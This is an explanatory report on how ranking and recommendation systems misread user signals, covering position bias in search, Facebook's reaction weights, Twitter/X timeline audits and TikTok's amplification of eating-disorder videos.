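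Even when the assumptions hold, the weights make the estimates noisier. If users examine position 20 with probability 0.05, one accidental click there counts as 20 clicks. In the simulations, the corrected ranker did worse with little data than the one trained on raw clicks, until the researchers capped the weights.

### Tests on real searches

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel also tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. They randomly swapped results for a week to estimate how likely users were to look at each position, then trained rankers on 21 days of clicks. To compare two rankers, they mixed both sets of results into one list and recorded whose results users clicked more. The ranker trained with the correction beat the one trained on raw clicks on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the engine's existing ranker, it won on 87, lost on 48 and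 tied on 83. This is good evidence that the correction can help in practice, although the researchers still measured success by clicks.

A larger test gave a much less favourable result. The Chinese search company Baidu has released records of over 1.2 billion search sessions and expert grades for about 397,000 query-result pairs. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) estimated position bias in four ways and found a strong bias towards the top each time. Correcting for it consistently improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve rankings, as measured by the expert grades. The next table shows this for language models that the researchers trained from scratch. The score adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more weight on higher positions.

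| How the model learned | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| From one result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| From the whole list together | 8.48 | 7.45 |

A random order scored about 6.7. BM25, a standard formula that matches query words to document words without learning from clicks, scored 9.54 and beat every click-trained model. In smaller models that re-ranked results using ready-made features, the correction made little difference, and the choice of features and training loss mattered much more.

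Position bias was clearly present, so its absence cannot explain the failure. Hager and colleagues suggest that experts and users may disagree about what is relevant. The models also learned only from the top ten results, while the experts graded documents from the top thousand candidates.

Baidu's ranker was probably also much better than the rankers in most simulations. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel generated their simulated clicks with a ranker trained on 1% of the graded data. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) argues that such tests are too easy, because weak rankers leave position and relevance largely unrelated. A working search engine usually puts good results near the top, so it is hard to tell how much position and relevance each contribute to their clicks.

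In their 2025 simulations, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke found that a strong past ranker does no harm in itself if the new model describes clicking correctly and the data can separate position from relevance. Problems arise when the new model's errors are related to where the old ranker placed results. In one simulation, the old ranker used 136 features of each result and the new model had only 100 of them, so the new model's estimates of position effects included some of the effect of the missing features. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appeared reduced the problem, but only if the old ranker had sometimes varied its order.

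More recent work on Baidu's data suggests that user behaviour contains information these methods missed. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, trained a ranker on how far down the page users went. The ranker relies on a model in which users stop when the best result they have found is sufficiently better than what they expect from the rest. It scored 9.10 on the same measure, compared with 7.60 for a ranker trained on clicks from the same sessions, but still fell short of BM25.

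Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, compared clicks with relevance labels written by a language model. Rankers trained on clicks did better on common queries, while those trained on the labels did better on less common ones. Clicks seemed to convey a page's authority and quality better, which a language model may miss when it judges only how well the text matches the query. So a disappointing result from one correction is not a reason to discard clicks altogether.

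### After correcting for position

A better ranking can leave less evidence for later improvements. In Ma's model, users stop sooner when the top results are good, so the log contains less data on lower results. The log also doesn't record why a user stopped after one result. They may have found what they wanted, given up because the result was poor, or never intended to look further. Ma suggests that a later outcome, such as a purchase, would help tell satisfied users from disappointed ones.

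Inverse propensity weighting doesn't address this problem, because it treats relevance as only the chance that someone who sees a result will click on it. People decide whether to click from a summary, before reading the page. In the second phase of the eye-tracking study, the rule about skipped results matched judgments of the summaries 83.1% of the time and judgments of the pages 78.2% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if some summaries make their pages look more relevant than they are. Wang and colleagues correct for some chatbot replies being more likely than others to prompt feedback, but they too have to assume that the feedback means approval.

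Suppose everyone who clicks on A finds what they wanted, but only one in six people who click on B do, because its title is misleading. The correction still gives B 600 and A 300, so the engine swaps them. Clicks per 1,000 searches rise from 420 to 660, as the examination model predicts, but clicks that lead people to what they wanted fall from 320 to 160.

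## Facebook's angry reaction: dislike counted as interest

In February 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the Like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Reactions are explicit feedback, and unlike a click on a misleading search result, an angry reaction lets the user express displeasure. But in *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed*, Krug (2016) announced that Facebook would initially take any reaction to mean the user wanted more posts of that type. The company hoped to learn over time how to weight each one.

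A year later, according to The Next Web (2017), Facebook began to count reactions slightly more than likes because it had found them to be a stronger sign of interest. Users had to press and hold or hover to pick a reaction, so a reaction probably did show stronger feeling, but it didn't show whether the feeling was favourable. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that a reaction actually counted five times as much as a like, which Facebook didn't disclose.

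### Points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a measure it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, said the feed would prioritise posts that spark conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with others. Facebook also had a business reason for the change, as comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, according to Hagey and Horwitz in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Most public knowledge of the MSI formula comes from a large collection of such documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

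At launch, the points were as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction of any kind | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Replies to event invitations also earned points. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article, adds that a comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. In simplified form, ranking posts by the interactions they are likely to produce means sorting them by

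score = Σ pointsᵢ × closeness × P(interactionᵢ)

which resembles the formula for X's feed.

The team had just over a month to choose the points. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. These are reasonable ways to find out what a comment is worth to the person who receives it, but they don't show whether other people were glad to see the post in their feeds. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, since the internal note didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

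### An insult outranks good news

Suppose Facebook shows two invented posts to 1,000 people each, and closeness is the same throughout. One post announces that the town library has reopened, and gets 200 likes and 20 loves. The other insults the town's teachers, and gets 20 likes and 80 angry faces. With the launch points, the scores are

Library: 200 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 300

Insult: 20 × 1 + 80 × 5 = 420

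The insult ranks higher than the library post, even though it pleased only 20 people and the library post pleased 220. The 80 people who objected to the insult supplied 400 of its 420 points, so it would have scored 20 if they had scrolled past.

When a user once asked for a dislike button, Zuckerberg replied in a public comment, "You can use the angry face." In December 2019 a Facebook researcher pointed out internally that the angry face was the opposite of a dislike button, because using it could lead to the user seeing more similar posts. It isn't clear whether Zuckerberg meant the remark seriously, and the company declined to comment on it.

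An angry comment added far more points than an angry reaction. If ten of the people who disliked the insult also wrote a sentence explaining why, their comments would add another 300 points. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and had a commercial interest in reversing it, but Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint when they warned of unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

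### From five points to zero

In late 2017, before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would put more controversial posts in the feed. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, the employee wrote, while one about a political figure punching another would get angry reactions and so be shown to more people. Colleagues answered that this was possible and that the company was working to avoid promoting posts that bait people into engaging, but nobody had yet measured the risk.

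In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many Facebook users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. That November, an internal analysis found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. A November 2019 study found that angry, haha and wow reactions seemed more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news than on other posts about civic issues and health.

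The most direct evidence of misreading came from the haha reaction. In July 2020 researchers compared reactions with viewers' opinions of posts about civic issues. The more hahas a post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Yet haha was the most common reaction to civic posts. Its meaning also varied between countries. An employee had warned in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a haha on a serious post as an insult.

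Facebook lowered the weights in stages. The table applies each stage to the two invented posts, leaving out comments.

| Period | Love | Angry | Library post | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5 | 5 | 300 | 420 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 4 | 280 | 340 |
| During 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 230 | 140 |
| From about October 2020 | 2 | 0 | 240 | 20 |

Accounts of the middle stages differ. Techdirt reports that Facebook cut only the angry face to four points in 2018, but Metz cites an internal note from December 2019, when all reactions still had the same weight. Metz gives the 1.5 figure only for the angry face. The table's use of the same value for love is an assumption, based on Facebook's decision in January 2020 to lower the reactions together.

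When a researcher asked that January why the weights were still equal, a colleague explained that the company was wary of "imposing judgement on different emotions' values". But giving every emotion the same positive weight was also a judgement, because it assumed that people who felt any of them wanted more. In the example, cutting every emotion's weight to 1.5 puts the library post first, because most of that post's points come from likes. The cut wouldn't help against a post that drew both likes and angry reactions.

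Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down after scoring them, often by halving the score. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation, a few posts scored as high as a billion, so they could lose half and still appear at the top.

Facebook chose zero partly for public relations reasons. Staff had considered giving the angry face half a point, and they asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend outside the company. After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. The same overhaul changed the weights of other reactions and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments, so the change to the angry face may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the unchanged activity suggests that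 Facebook had gained little from rewarding anger, even by its own measures.

### Was anger too rare to matter?

Facebook gave love, haha, wow and sad the same five points as angry, but much of the coverage left the impression that it had singled out anger. The Washington Post's headline began "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", and Techdirt's writer admits to missing on first reading that the other emojis earned five points too. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, adds that users clicked love 11 billion times a week and angry only 429 million times, or about 26 to 1. The Cato Institute makes the same objection and defends the higher weight by arguing that people choose these emojis less often than the default like, so each one is a stronger signal of interest.

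The figures do show that anger didn't dominate the formula for Facebook's feed as a whole. With equal weights, angry faces supplied less than 4% of the points from those two reactions, and an even smaller share once likes and comments are included.

Anger's small share of all reactions doesn't rule out a large effect on particular kinds of post, because a feed ranks posts against each other. If 990 of 1,000 posts get 26 loves each and the other ten get 100 angry faces each, love is about 26 times as common as anger, as it was on Facebook. But at five points per reaction, each angry post scores 500 and each of the others scores 130, so the ten angry posts take the top places. If the same angry faces were spread evenly over all 1,000 posts, anger's total share would be just as small, but they would hardly affect the order.

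The 2019 study suggests that real angry reactions were more common on the posts Facebook least wanted to promote. Their effect depends heavily on how much more common they were, which a finding of "more frequent" doesn't establish. The effect on an individual would also depend on their friends and groups, and weekly totals for the whole platform don't show those differences.

Cato's point about rarity supports treating a reaction as evidence of strong feeling, but that feeling can be fury at the post. Wolfe argues more convincingly that the angry face deserves some weight because anger can be justified. People may react angrily to a video of police abuse because they are angry at the police and want others to see it. A weight of zero leaves out these users' approval of the post, while a positive weight also counts anger at the post as approval. Facebook couldn't tell the two groups apart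 from the emoji alone, so it would have needed other evidence, such as survey answers about whether people wanted to see the post.

### Facebook's defence and the limits of the documents

Facebook defended the aim of MSI and how it had developed the measure. A spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", since the feed had long considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests on some users before launch. Facebook also said it continually updated the formula using research and user feedback. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterisations and of attributing false motives to staff. The Independent reported that he also wrote that Facebook's systems were not designed to reward provocative content and that key parts were designed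 to do the opposite.

Some internal evidence supports the company. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. The number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Clegg may also be right about the designers' intentions. But a formula that adds five points for an angry face will reward a provocative post whatever its designers intended. Facebook's later cuts to that weight are hard to explain unless its staff had come to see this as a problem.

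In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on harmful content, says that many of the documents are casual posts and comment threads by people with no part in the decisions. Names and job titles are redacted, so readers often can't tell whose opinions mattered. This is a good reason not to make too much of the 2017 warning, but it matters less for the point values and the cuts, which appear in notes and announcements about the metric.

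The claim that the new ranking made politics nastier rests on weaker evidence. In 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. But this is the party's own account of its motives, and a party that has chosen to attack its opponents can conveniently blame an algorithm. European parties also complained mainly about the emphasis on reshares, and Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. So even if the new ranking did make politics nastier, the angry reaction may have contributed little.

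Facebook's leaders were reluctant to change how the feed treated reshares. In the spring of 2020, the company stopped boosting posts about civic issues and health for the comments and shares they were likely to attract through chains of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed a wider version, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Under that condition, a change that prevented 1,000 furious comments could count as a loss of up to 30,000 MSI points, even if everyone involved was glad to avoid the argument.

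## Twitter's timeline: what users engaged with and what they said they wanted

A platform can't learn from comment counts whether users would miss the posts they commented on. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about individual tweets and compared their answers with what the ranking algorithm had picked for them. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

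### Two timelines for each person

In February 2023 the researchers used a crowd-working site to recruit 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets the person would have seen from the accounts they followed. This reverse-chronological timeline is a useful baseline because angry tweets in the algorithmic timeline might only reflect the person's choice to follow angry people.

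Participants then rated the tweets from both timelines in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author was, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also marked which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when using Twitter. People could take part up to four times, and 1,730 surveys passed the attention checks.

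The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD). An effect of 0.47 means the average gap between a person's two timelines was 0.47 times the typical spread between different people's chronological timelines. The percentages, which count even slight anger, come from a longer version that Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) released under the same title.

| Measure | Effect of the algorithm (SD) | Chronological | Algorithmic |
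|---|---|---|---|
| Author angry, all tweets | +0.47 | 18% | 26% |
| Reader angry, all tweets | +0.27 | 15% | 20% |
| Author angry, political tweets | +0.75 | 52% | 62% |
| Reader angry, political tweets | +0.37 | 47% | 51% |
| Tweet leans left or right | +0.24 (strength of lean) | 59% | 66% |
| Author hostile to the opposing side | +0.24 | 37% | 44% |
| Reader feels worse about the other side | −0.17 (feelings towards it) | 34% | 38% |

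In the last three rows, the percentages are shares of political tweets, while the effects cover all tweets and count non-political ones as neutral. Both timelines had about the same number of political tweets, so the algorithm mainly changed which political tweets people saw.

The algorithmic timeline left readers feeling happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave them happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep people coming back.

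### Wanted tweets and unwanted ones

The results on preference differ between political tweets and tweets as a whole.

| Do you want tweets like this? | All, chronological | All, algorithmic | Political, chronological | Political, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 63% | 65% | 60% | 56% |
| Indifferent | 24% | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| No | 13% | 13% | 16% | 22% |

When asked directly, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall to those in the chronological timeline (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline's selection (0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. By the logic of revealed preference, that makes the algorithmic timeline better.

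Users wanted more than half of even the political tweets that the algorithm picked, so the figures don't show that people hated their timelines. Anger is also not the only possible reason for the extra rejections. For left-leaning users, the algorithm doubled the share of political tweets that leaned right, from 8% to 16%, and some of these users may have rejected tweets because of the side they came from.

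### A timeline built from the answers

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues made a third timeline for each person by re-ranking the tweets that person had already rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The two original timelines overlapped a little, so a typical person had rated nearly 18 different tweets. That person wanted about 11 of them, so the new timeline was little more than the old tweets with the unwanted ones removed.

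The timeline based on users' stated preferences contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithmic timeline, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so a larger share of the remaining attacks targeted the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two timelines.

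The researchers avoided much of this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more from their own side. This didn't lower the timeline's score by users' own ratings, because it only chose between tweets they had rated equally. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it. A platform that searched all its tweets might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome.

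Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by engagement favoured users' own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced the effect. Preferring one's own party may be more deliberate than preferring one's own racial or religious group. If so, the partisan preference belongs partly to the reflective side of the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and asking people what they want won't remove it.

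### How close a survey answer comes to approval

A survey answer can show whether a reply was delighted or furious, so it is better evidence of approval than the reply itself. But approval also requires knowing the relevant facts, which the survey didn't provide. A reader can say they want a false tweet that flatters their party, or reject an accurate one that embarrasses it. Stated preference is therefore still a proxy, but its errors differ enough from those of engagement that each can partly correct the other. Milli and colleagues want platforms to give stated preferences more weight without discarding engagement.

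When users are asked whether they want to be shown more tweets like this one, their answer also depends on whether they have in mind what they actually want or what they ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on each. People enjoyed the recommendations based on actual preferences more. With those based on ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

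Researchers can also ask users about their values instead of about individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set weights on basic human values, and the system re-ranked their feeds to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, these feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. This suggests that engagement and stated values are separate signals, but it doesn't establish that people were better off with the new feeds.

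### Angry replies on X

A later study of X (formerly Twitter) suggests why the algorithm might choose political tweets that don't suit users. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 values, such as tradition and caring. They then had a language model label the values expressed in the users' feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

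Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched users' values. Replies matched those values less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that conflicted with them. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people argue with posts they object to and that the algorithm, which at one time weighted replies far more heavily than likes, learns to show them more such posts. They have little direct evidence for this, since replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 acts of engagement they recorded, which would be about 65 replies. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, goes too far in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite.

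Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He added that in July 2026 X had boosted that prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't easily check the size of that drop, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2023 audit describes X today.

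### Limits of the audit

Some of the effects the study measured in February 2023 may come from decisions unrelated to predicted engagement. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost the tweets of its owner, Elon Musk. Musk denied it, but the algorithm amplified his account far more than any other in the data.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). If Epstein and colleagues are right that the mismatch is worse for Democrats, the audit may overstate how much Twitter users in general disliked the algorithm's political choices.

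Participants also had to consider every tweet, when they would normally scroll past many, and some may have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets. As a check, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label each tweet's political lean, its hostility and its author's emotions. These labels showed similar effects, and even more anger in the political tweets the algorithm chose. Readers' own biases are therefore unlikely to have produced those results, but the researchers couldn't use GPT-4 to check what readers felt or wanted.

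### Experiments on live feeds

The audit compared timelines at a single moment. Field experiments that change people's feeds for weeks can test whether the effects last. Those published in 2026 support the audit's findings on content more clearly than its findings on how people feel.

William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, so they knew exactly what each algorithm did. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. A third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and after the election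 its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. This is the closest confirmation of the audit on another platform, though Bluesky's users lean left.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. Despite the increase in engagement, switching had no significant effect on well-being. It also had no significant effect on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other), so the ill feeling that readers reported tweet by tweet didn't build up into measurably greater hostility.

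Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people still following the conservative activist accounts they had started following because of the algorithm. Because people keep following such accounts, the audit's chronological baseline already contained some of the algorithm's influence, as Milli and colleagues had warned it might.

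*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a kinder feed won't necessarily please its users. The six-month experiment randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either to a control group, which kept the platforms' own ranking, or to one of five rankers that promoted constructive or informative posts in their desktop feeds. Together, the rankers reduced affective polarisation slightly, by 0.027 SD compared with the control group, but users' ratings of their recent experiences also fell, by 0.038 SD. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking wasn't maximising time spent.

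Most of that decline came from two rankers, one that added news from credible outlets and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the new material may have been unpleasant to read or may have displaced posts that people valued. The ranker most relevant to the audit promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD and had no significant effect on reported experience. Removing hostile posts therefore seems to do little harm to users' experience, but it is less certain that users will notice an improvement.

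### Different effects on different users

A ranking can work well on average but badly for some users. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied Reddit's largest forum for US political news, measuring engagement by comments and quality by ratings of publishers' credibility. He used Reddit's published code to reconstruct the score that ordered the posts. When one post's score barely overtakes another's, the two swap places although little else about them has changed, much as in the swap experiments on search results. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%.

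This estimate let Moehring separate the chance that a user saw a post from the chance that they would comment once they saw it. He then simulated a feed that ranked posts by how likely each user was to comment. Users who usually commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so. Those who usually commented on articles from less credible publishers saw even more of them and commented on them more. The share of negative comments rose slightly for the average user and rose most among people who preferred less credible publishers.

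In the simulations, a feed that maximised engagement with credible publishers lost 5.0% of all engagement. A compromise lost only 2.0% and raised credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points. These predictions come from a model of commenting, so a reader who comments on dubious articles to correct them counts as someone who prefers dubious publishers.

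## Eating-disorder videos: repeated viewing treated as a request for more

TikTok's ranker can misread users who never write a comment, because it also learns from how they watch. The app's main screen, the For You page, plays a series of full-screen videos, including ones from people the user doesn't follow. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a research review (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), lists the signals used to rank them, including likes, comments, shares, watch time, replays, pauses and how fast the user swipes. Videos average about 30 seconds, so an hour of viewing gives the ranker at least 120 records of what held the user's attention.

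Someone with an eating disorder may find it hard to look away from a video about dieting or other people's bodies because it makes them anxious or makes them compare themselves unfavourably with others. The platform records a long view, just as it would for someone who enjoyed the video.

### What TikTok delivered to patients and controls

Scott Griffiths and colleagues at the University of Melbourne measured how much such material reached people with eating disorders. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024), they analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. That is about 11,000 videos per person, or nearly 380 a day.

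The participants donated their own data. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a later study. Users download a file from TikTok that lists the videos they received, and a program looks up each video's hashtags and whether the user liked it. The 2024 study used fixed lists of hashtags to identify videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, as well as "toxic" videos, which promote the illness like the older pro-anorexia websites. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a psychotherapist's article about the 2024 study, quotes the main results.

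| Type of video | Extra deliveries to patients | Compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 times as many |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 times as many |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 times as many |
| Toxic eating-disorder | +4,343% | 44 times as many |

The last figure is relative to what the controls received, so it doesn't show how common toxic videos were. If one in every 100,000 of the controls' videos was toxic, about 44 in 100,000 of the patients' videos would have been, which is still well under one in a thousand. The million videos also came from only 91 people's feeds, and a few unusual feeds can have a large effect on the estimate for a rare category. The dieting figure is smaller but probably a better guide to an ordinary day on the app, since dieting videos are common in many people's feeds.

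Patients whose feeds leaned more heavily towards these videos had more severe symptoms. That could mean that the videos made people worse, that more severe illness changed what people watched, or both.

### Likes differed much less than deliveries

Patients liked the videos at only a slightly higher rate than controls did, but they were shown far more dieting videos. If likes had caused that gap, the patients' like rate should have been far higher than the controls'. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues take this to suggest a feedback loop driven by passive signals such as watch time.

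Some invented numbers show why passive signals are the likelier cause. Suppose dieting videos start as 2% of a patient's feed. She lingers on 60% of them and on 30% of other videos, but she likes 3.3% of them and 3% of the others. After each round, the ranker sets a topic's new share in proportion to the responses it drew:

new share = s × a / [ s × a + (1 − s) × b ]

Here s is the old share, a is the response rate for dieting videos and b is the rate for everything else.

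| Rounds | Share if the ranker counts lingering | Share if it counts likes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 40% | 3.2% |

Eating-disorder videos stay at 2% of the feed for a control who responds equally to every topic. In the patient's feed, they reach 4.4 times that share after just over two rounds if the ranker counts lingering and after about sixteen if it counts likes. A real feed mixes in other material, so their share would not grow unchecked like this.

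The study makes it likely that something other than likes drove most of the gap in deliveries. Watch time is the obvious candidate, but only by elimination, and the elimination is incomplete. A small difference in likes could produce a large difference in deliveries if the loop ran for long enough. Even if likes were ruled out, watch time wouldn't be the only remaining candidate, because TikTok also uses searches, follows, comments and visits to other users' profiles.

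Nor does a low like rate prove that patients disliked the videos, since people leave many videos they enjoy unliked.

Patients said they found it much harder to disengage from TikTok than controls did, and they reported comparing their appearance with that of people on the app much more often, by 0.86 standard deviations. But their data showed no statistically significant difference in total time on the app. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a company that screened for unusually heavy use would probably have missed many of these patients.

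### Watching while wanting to stop

Researchers had to ask people to find out whether they wanted these videos. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed young people in Britain who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. The paper covers the 17 of 30 interviewees who talked about TikTok's effects on them. All 17 were women aged 18 to 25, and most had experienced anorexia.

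Several users described watching videos they did not want. One said that after she watched a single video she knew she shouldn't, she got "more and more and more". Another knew that engaging with such posts would bring more of them but found them too compelling to scroll past. A third had told TikTok she was not interested, but she had also opened the accounts behind the posts and hated herself for it. "I never sought it out," she said. One woman tried to spend less time on TikTok because she had so little control over what it showed her.

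These women resemble the hooked viewers in the hypothetical audience at the start. Parnell and colleagues describe the pull the women felt as "morbid curiosity", a phrase from one interviewee. Heike Bartel, one of the researchers, told LBC that users who stay on a message long enough are shown more of it, whether or not they approve.

Some interviewees had looked for the material themselves. One said that part of her went looking for photos of underweight people, though she didn't want to. The woman who spoke of morbid curiosity described almost wanting to find material that would make her feel worse. A search is much more deliberate than a long view, and a system could reasonably treat it as a stronger sign of interest. But neither woman endorsed her searching, and both attributed it to the illness.

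The interviews show that unwanted viewing happens, but not how common it is, because the paper includes only people who brought up TikTok's effects. The interviewees also couldn't see how the ranker worked. Parnell and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees' accounts are not definitive evidence about the ranker, and call for research that records what people watch, for how long, and what TikTok shows them next.

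### When a like for recovery brings something else

A ranker that groups videos too broadly can misread even a sincere like. One interviewee thought she had liked a video about recovering from an eating disorder. After that, she said, her feed filled with videos about disordered eating, and she couldn't stop them from appearing. TikTok seemed to have treated her like of a recovery video as an interest in eating disorders.

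*Blurring the Boundaries* supports part of her account. In data from 42 patients, those who got more recovery videos from TikTok also tended to get more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 is a perfect match). Because heavy users get more of everything, the researchers also adjusted for total videos, and the correlation was still 0.81. The researchers suggest that both kinds of video hold the same people's attention, which leads the ranker to treat them as related.

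The researchers examined 250 posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained elements that promoted disordered eating, such as weight comparisons. About a quarter of the relevant videos in the patients' feeds had both recovery and pro-disorder hashtags, and the main analysis excluded these. A better label for "recovery" would therefore help only if it were based on the video's content rather than its maker's description.

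Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had current or past eating disorders. Participants found support and recovery content on the same platforms that drew them into repetitive body-focused videos. A ranker that removed all eating-disorder videos would also remove material that some patients value. *Blurring the Boundaries* found no link between receiving more recovery videos and severity of symptoms, but its sample of 42 people was too small to detect a weak or moderate one.

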